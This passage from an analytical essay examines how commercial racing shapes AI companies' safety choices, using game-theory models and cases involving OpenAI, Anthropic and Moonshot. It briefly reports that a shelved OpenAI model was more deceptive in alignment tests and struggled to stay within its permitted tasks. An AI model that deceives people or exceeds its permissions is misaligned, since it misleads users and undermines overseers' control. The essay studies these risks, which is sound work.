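- Reckless against a careful rival: 0.90 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.10 × 50 = 67
- Careful against a reckless rival: 0.90 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.10 × 50 = 13
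- Both reckless: 0.82 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.18 × 50 = 32 each

| Payoff to this company | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 48 | 13 |
| This company is reckless | 67 | 32 |

A company gets 19 more by being reckless in either column, so each chooses recklessness whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 32 instead of the 48 it would have had if both had been careful, and a disaster is nine times as likely. This happens even though neither company has misjudged the odds or wishes anyone harm. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

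How bad would a disaster have to be for the company before caution paid? Call the company's own loss L. Against a careful rival, caution is worth 49 − 0.02L and recklessness 72 − 0.10L. Against a reckless rival, the figures are 18 − 0.10L and 41 − 0.18L. In both cases recklessness wins 23 more in expected prize money and adds eight percentage points of risk, so caution is better only if

0.08 × L > 23, which means L > 287.5

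If the prize is 50 instead of 100, the 23 becomes 11.5 and the threshold halves to 143.75. In this game a company's own loss must always be at least 2.875 times the prize. That condition is hard for a business to meet, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A company with large businesses outside AI has more to lose than a specialist does. Executives who think a disaster might kill them and their families also have more at stake than money. The game's prediction of recklessness is therefore more reliable for disasters that would bankrupt a company than for those that would end the world.

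The table leaves out harm to outsiders. If a disaster also causes other people a loss of 1,000, their expected loss rises from 20 to 180 when both companies turn reckless, but this loss doesn't change either company's best choice. Competition also matters, because a company with no rival, sure of the prize, would expect 97 from caution and 85 from accepting a 10% chance of disaster. It would therefore be careful even if it ignored outsiders completely.

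The result also depends on the gap between first and second place. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, so the total is still 100. Against a careful rival, recklessness now earns 45.4 and caution earns 48. Against a reckless rival, recklessness earns 32 and caution earns 34.6. Caution is better in both cases, so the race disappears. With the original prize, the race would also disappear if recklessness raised a company's chance of winning from 50% to less than about 59%. Whether a real market is a race therefore depends partly on what the runner-up earns and how much time a company saves by skipping tests.

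### Teams, enmity and information

Real companies can choose among many levels of safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four variables:

- *n*, the number of teams.
- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. If µ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
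- *s*, the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

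Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. Gain and cost balance when

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams or more enmity lowers safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

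Armstrong and colleagues then worked out two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where everyone knows everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
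| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowledge increases the risk in this model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its own capability. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take every precaution if it is far ahead of the second team, but almost none if it is only just ahead. A close and well-publicised contest is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear front-runner. At low enmity and low µ, however, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

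Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

A shareholder who gets nothing if a rival wins, and nothing if there is a disaster, has an enmity of 1 even if they dislike nobody. On the same scale, the two companies in the worked game have an enmity of two-thirds, and their threshold of 287.5 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.26. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging projects or sharing discoveries. Owning shares in a rival would similarly reduce a company's enmity.

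### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In that model, a team gives up precautions to improve its score, but precautions don't use up any budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), safety competes with speed for scarce resources. The model's companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the company down.

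In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies means more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

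All three results appear in a smaller example, which is invented and much simpler than a full economic model. Keep the prize of 100 and the loss of 50. A company spends a share *f* of its resources on speed, and if it arrives first, the chance of disaster is *f*/2. Arriving first is then worth

(1 − *f*/2) × 100 − (*f*/2) × 50 = 100 − 75*f*

The company moves resources towards speed until

100 − 150*f* = U

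The left side is the value of a little more speed after allowing for the danger it adds. U is the value to the company of still being in the race, which it loses once any company finishes. Companies with worse prospects (a lower U) choose a higher *f*, meaning they hurry and take less care.

Splitting the industry lowers U, because each company's chance of the prize shrinks while its loss in a disaster stays at 50. As U falls, *f* rises. When U reaches zero, *f* is two-thirds and the chance of disaster is one-third. With N companies, the arrival of AGI is then worth (2/3 × 100)/N − (1/3 × 50) to each of them, which is zero when N is four. With more than four companies, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI.

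Extra resources bring the arrival closer. This raises U and makes companies more careful if the arrival is worth having, but otherwise it lowers U further and makes them hurry more. The table assumes that companies discount the future by 5% a year, and that the whole industry would take two and a half years on average to get there if it put all its resources into speed.

| Companies sharing the pool | Value of AGI's arrival to each | Chance of disaster | Chance with ten times the resources |
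|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +23 | 27.1% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | −10 | 36.2% | 36.8% |

In the example, all eight companies race even though each expects to lose by it, because dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a disaster caused by the others. Each expects to lose about 9 by racing and about 15 by dropping out while the other seven carry on. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Since a catastrophe would also hit companies outside the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible. The article also describes a more hopeful result. If one company can credibly commit to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down too, because a safer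 rival makes the race worth more to everyone still in it.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, because it depends on how executives value the prize and the loss. The real pool of resources also isn't fixed, since a new competitor with a persuasive pitch can attract money that would otherwise have gone outside the industry. If the industry is already above the critical number, that competitor increases the danger both by splitting the market and by enlarging the pool.

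### Whether more rivals always means more danger

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and catastrophe follows if anyone crosses an unknown threshold. The danger therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A stricter player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players loosen their restrictions equally, to a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

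Polborn finds that two is the worst number of players, but by Polborn's own formula, two players are worse than three only if the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. In the worked game the prize is twice the loss, so a third company would make things slightly worse. With more players, one player's slight loosening is less likely to change who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. But each player also has a smaller expected prize to protect, which encourages loosening.

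The two findings differ partly because the danger arises differently in the models. More companies are worse if each additional careless company adds its own danger, or if safety has to come out of a limited budget. If the danger depends only on the most reckless company, the number of companies matters less than which company that is. In all these models, one company is safer than two, provided that it values what it would lose. None of them includes the harm a monopoly could do with its power, which is also part of the commercial argument.

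### Separating the prize from the externality

A company may take too much risk because it wants to beat its rivals, or because other people bear most of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two causes separately. In the model, three companies pass through a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

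Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. Removing the contest for the prize before the externality closes more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and for 65% when the two orders are averaged. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share is 44%.

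These percentages depend on the assumption that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Impatience and the externality could explain only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if companies would race that fast, but not whether they would.

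Gan's common rule is also based only on the companies' own stakes, not on losses to everyone else, so even the 69-month pace may not be the best one for society. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

Most of these models assume the catastrophe comes from a misaligned AI, so the harms they describe mostly belong to both channels at once. In Gan's model, for example, the danger grows with the system's capability. But the worked game doesn't require misalignment. The disaster could equally come from an obedient system that an attacker steals or a customer misuses.

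### When companies can watch each other

The companies in the worked game each choose once, at the same time. Real companies release a model every few months and watch what the others do, so they might be able to restrain each other without government intervention.

Two 2026 papers by the economists Fudenberg and Koh model how competition affects the risks companies take. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both are exposed to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, either racing or keeping to the pace of safety knowledge can be an equilibrium. When the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and even purely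 selfish firms hold themselves back.

That seriously challenges the commercial argument, because it suggests that companies slow down when it matters most. The slowdown depends on companies being able to see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Information therefore makes the race safer here, whereas it usually makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, because teams in that older model can't respond to what they learn by offering restraint in return.

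*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop racing permanently. In the model, firms that see each other perfectly and trust each other to be rational always stop before a certain point. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

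A change to the worked game shows how such a situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the chance of disaster is 18% whenever anyone is reckless, and a disaster loses each company 150. Two careful companies get 46 each, and one that turns reckless gets only 38.6, so it has no reason to switch. But a careful company facing a reckless one gets −10.6, and would get 14 if it were reckless too. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Trust or good monitoring could solve this coordination problem. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, companies would break any promise they could break without penalty.

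In this version, the size of the loss doesn't affect a company's choice when its rival is reckless, because the disaster is equally likely whether or not the company holds back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its whole argument on the loss cancelling out in this way. A company that was sure somebody else would go ahead would have no more reason to hold back if the disaster were ten times worse.

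In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh read this as a sign of a coordination problem. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a pause that binds everyone, so we can't tell from the statements which game the companies are in.

### Reputation and customers who pay for safety

In the worked game, a reckless winner collects the full prize, but the prize would be smaller if customers noticed the recklessness and paid less. A reduction of just over 26% is enough to make caution the better choice against a careful rival, but against a reckless rival the reduction has to exceed 46%. If the reduction falls between those levels, a careful industry can stay careful, but a reckless one stays reckless.

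Whether customers would impose such a discount depends on the kind of harm. A business quickly finds out if an AI agent deletes its files, and it can switch to a competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety and product quality are hard to separate. But it finds that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Customers can't learn from experience which company is less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened, and even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

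Reputation has the same limit. It restrains a company that expects to survive its mistakes and be held responsible for them, but it does much less if a disaster would bankrupt the company or nobody could trace the cause. A careful company may also suffer from a careless company's mistakes if the public blames AI in general. Adding customers and reputation to the models therefore makes their conclusion much weaker for ordinary faults, but hardly any weaker for catastrophes that mostly harm outsiders.

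### Uncertain danger

Nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster, whereas the players in the worked game know theirs. Uncertainty alone changes little for a company that maximises expected profit, because an average estimate of 10% affects its decision in the same way as a known 10%.

Disagreement about the risk, by contrast, can make a company reckless. Suppose each company would lose 300 in a disaster, just above the threshold, so that two companies with correct beliefs would be careful. But one believes that being reckless would bring a 5% chance of disaster, when the true figure is 10%. It expects 61 from recklessness and 43 from caution, so it races. Even if the other company stays careful, the true chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly underestimates the risk. Optimists are also more likely to found an AI company.

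People differ in temperament as well as belief. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which a safe move advances a company one step, and an unsafe move advances it one and a half steps but carries a growing risk of a setback. The language models that played it tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Variety among executives would mean that some are more careful than the theory predicts, but this would do little to reduce the danger if it depends on the least careful one.

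Uncertainty can also lead to restraint. A frightening but survivable accident could raise everyone's estimate of the danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, greater danger makes pacing more likely. Before any such accident, though, disagreement probably makes the race worse than it is in the simple models.

### State rivals

Most of these models include only companies, but governments compete over AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for a national race as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On those payoffs, each state should race.

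Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs. They argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well, and that arriving first might not bring domination over others. The table also treats the opponent's choice as given, but when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. They accept that racing could be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but find that certainty implausible. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, though according to its report the model doesn't capture the full complexity of the race.

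A state has more reason for caution than a company in one respect, because a disaster that kills its citizens is its own loss rather than an externality. But it may also value winning more if it believes its survival depends on being first. The models can't show which effect is larger.

A foreign rival mostly strengthens the prediction that companies will hurry. Domestic rules can't reach it, and companies that want to avoid a common rule can use it as an argument against one. It also changes the explanation, since a company that hurries because its government fears another state is under political pressure. Removing that company's commercial rivals and investors would not necessarily slow it down.

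## Testing whether commercial pressure changes what AI companies do

The race models predict that companies take more risk when rivals are close, the prize is large and most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Frontier companies seem to face these conditions. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling up AI over five years, and points out that the companies must outpace competitors to earn that money back. Mills also reports the opposite view, held by President Trump among others, that the threat of civil or criminal liability gives companies enough reason to make their products safe. Both are claims about incentives, and finding out which incentive has more effect requires evidence of how the companies behave.

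### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of event would suggest that pressure is changing conduct, though each can have another cause:

- *A company weakens a safety commitment after a rival's move.* It may also have learned that the commitment was badly designed.
- *A company cuts testing time before a launch.* Its tests may have become faster.
- *Executives overrule staff who ask for more caution.* Staff can be wrong, and executives in every industry overrule them.

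A fourth kind of evidence, a company taking a costly precaution that its rivals don't, would suggest resistance to commercial pressure. The cost matters most here because a precaution that customers would have demanded anyway is little indication of what a company will give up for safety.

Timing alone is poor evidence of motive, because something is always happening in this industry. Suppose five companies each release a major model every three months, at random times. That makes 20 releases a year, and the chance that at least one falls within any given two weeks is

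1 − e^(−20 × 14/365) ≈ 54%

If a company picked the date of a policy change at random, the date would, more often than not, fall within two weeks of a rival's launch.

Stated reasons are better evidence than dates, but they aren't fully reliable either. A company may find it easier to blame competition for a broken promise, which shifts part of the responsibility to its rivals, than to admit that the promise was too expensive or too hard to keep. Internal messages from the time of the decision, like the emails The New York Times saw, are better evidence still, but few of the cases below include any.

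### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Competition initially worked in favour of safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, according to Anthropic's announcement of a later version (Anthropic 2026). Under the first version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever other companies did. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's was adequate yet, but that both reflected "real and costly commitments".

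The hurried testing of GPT-4 Omni in May 2024 was an early trial of this framework.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and added a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." The company set itself four conditions. It would first

1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had really changed,
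2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has put a dangerous system on the market, a second one may add little danger, so a company could truthfully say that it had not made things much worse. The fourth condition is stronger, at least if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the industry, because when it lowered its safeguards, each of the others could lower theirs to just above that level.

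The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI gave in to that pressure. OpenAI did not name any company, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open model had shaken investors three months earlier. OpenAI has kept the framework, and in 2026 described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The second condition requires a public acknowledgement, so outsiders should learn of it if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

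Evidence about testing time from the same spring is harder to interpret. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But the revised framework also relied on automated tests, backed up by in-depth reviews, and automation can save weeks without making a test worse. To tell whether the shorter reviews were worse, an outsider would need to know how many faults they missed that the longer ones would have caught.

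### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with a cap of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

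The evidence of investor pressure is unusually direct. In explaining its restructuring plans in December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, then agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round in 2025. It could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Investors set these terms, though competition was part of the reason OpenAI needed so much money.

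The investors did not get everything in OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

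The conversion therefore shows that investors could change the company's structure and that public officials could limit the change. It does not show whether any model became less safe. Its most likely effect on conduct is indirect, because without the old cap on returns, shareholders gain more if OpenAI is first. The cap would have made a difference only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but that is the outcome the commercial argument is about.

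### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed the wording of its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The commitment implied that the company would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind.

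Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second, more ambitious list contains what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement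 to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they would help anyone build a weapon. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are released before such trials finish. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards at the highest levels may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

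Two of these problems, the unclear tests and the impossible security, would exist even for a company with no rivals, but such a company could have waited until the tests improved or the security became possible. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected to lose its place among the leaders if it waited. So even by Anthropic's own account, competition explains much of the change.

No particular move by a rival seems to have caused the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year. On timing alone, the change could just as easily be linked to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head in the same month.

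Outsiders disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he finds oversimplified but not wrong. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true, but many people, including some who discussed it with Anthropic's staff, had understood the promise to be unconditional. The research organisation GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without lowering any safeguard already in place.

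Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains how the company's promises now depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
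| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover |

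The last row describes a close race against a careless rival. *Racing to the Precipice* and the two-company game both identify this situation as especially dangerous, and it is where Anthropic has promised least. The second row's conditions are also harder to meet than they sound, because a single competitor with weak or unknown safeguards cancels the promise.

A company's promise to be careful if its rivals are can also be read more favourably, as an offer that rewards rivals for being careful. In a coordination problem, such offers can lead everyone to act safely. But the offer works only if rivals can prove they are being careful, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge.

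Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed its definition of dramatic acceleration, so that the test would not be met if AI did much of the research but overall progress held steady because other sources of progress slowed down. The company said it wanted to capture runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That explanation is believable, and the change doesn't mention rivals, but a company that wanted to postpone its obligations might have made the same edit.

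### Costly choices at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards under its old policy, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so without an agreement with its competitors. By its own account the cost was reasonable, so the case shows that one company can take precautions alone when they are fairly cheap.

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic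 in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases.

This is the clearest case of a frontier company accepting a commercial loss for a principle. It is directly relevant to the commercial channel because the refusal concerned what an obedient model might do for its user. But Anthropic may not have expected such a severe response, and its stand may have won it some customers and recruits. Its refusal to sell for one purpose is also weak evidence of whether it would slow its research.

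### A shelved model and three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI later wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

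OpenAI held back a finished flagship model after tests found a fault, although no agreement obliged its rivals to wait. In the imaginary rushed release described earlier, a company whose rivals were also free to release went ahead.

OpenAI probably lost a moderate amount by withholding the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the gap in OpenAI's schedule lasted between two and six weeks, although the company must also have spent a good deal on a model it did not sell. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its permissions, and another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face breach would have hurt a company preparing to sell shares. The decision shows that OpenAI could resist the pressure to be first, but not what it would do if a model satisfied all its customers and endangered only other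 people.

This still contrasts sharply with the months before the breach, when executives rushed tests despite warnings. The breach may have led the company to expect worse consequences from carelessness.

On October 9, less than two weeks after the report about GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

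The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside organisation that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

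The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to talk to outside evaluators can still share something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who make trouble. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules were at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke them.

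Even if the researchers are right, commercial pressure might not be the explanation, since organisations without competitors also punish staff who embarrass them. Whatever the motive, the case could make other employees less willing to talk. That matters because outsiders learn about rushed tests and overruled warnings mainly from staff.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Some of the best evidence of restraint comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made the model's weights public in November. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

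Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The model is less dangerous than it could have been, but much better at hacking than the one it replaced. The precaution was more valuable because Moonshot took it before release, since a company cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Removing knowledge before release is one of the few safeguards that users can't simply switch off, though someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the knowledge back in.

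The commercial sacrifice looks small, since most customers don't choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and in early December Moonshot's model still led its open-weight competitors on one widely used index. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators at home or abroad. Still, a company competing on published scores chose a lower one for the sake of safety, which would not have been predicted by a race model in which every company gives up all the safety it can.

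### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on October 26, 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. On the prospectus's opening page, Anthropic tells investors that its directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors must also consider the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

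Reports quote four passages from the risk factors that bear on the commercial argument:

- *Danger.* Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan adds that people inside the company share this concern.
- *Concentration.* Nolan quotes a warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and destabilise the geopolitical order.
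- *Competition.* Mills reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.
- *Uninsurable harm.* Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that "no single insurer", and potentially not the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

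The passage on insurance is the clearest example of an externality. If all the world's insurers could not pay for a disaster, the company could not either, and most of the loss would fall on other people.

Such statements are weak evidence of how companies behave, though. Securities law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Nearly every prospectus mentions competition. A company that markets itself on safety also has some reason to describe its technology as powerful and dangerous. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, as one would expect in a document written for potential investors.

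Companies still rarely warn about racing or concentrated power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Almost none acknowledged that companies might race at the expense of safety or that AI might centralise power, although a panel of 272 experts had placed both among the most severe risks. Even the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample wrote mostly about other risks, with 85% acknowledging discrimination and 15% acknowledging misalignment. The sample did not include Anthropic or OpenAI because neither was publicly listed. How openly a company discusses these risks therefore doesn't show how much pressure it feels, so Anthropic's frankness is not evidence that it feels more pressure than companies that stay silent.

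A more useful question is whether Anthropic would slow down alone, because the answer commits the company to something. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that it would not. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but regards other measures to slow the frontier as useless unless the whole industry adopts them. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But he thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business, so the prospectus may make it look less restrained than it is.

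Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had taken nearly the same position a month earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second, common limits on speed, would need the participation of the other companies in democratic countries and, in part, the support of governments. The third would need international agreement. Amodei thus believed that slowing down was necessary but did not promise that Anthropic would do it alone. The race models predict this behavior, though it also fits a sincere belief that a lone slowdown would achieve nothing.

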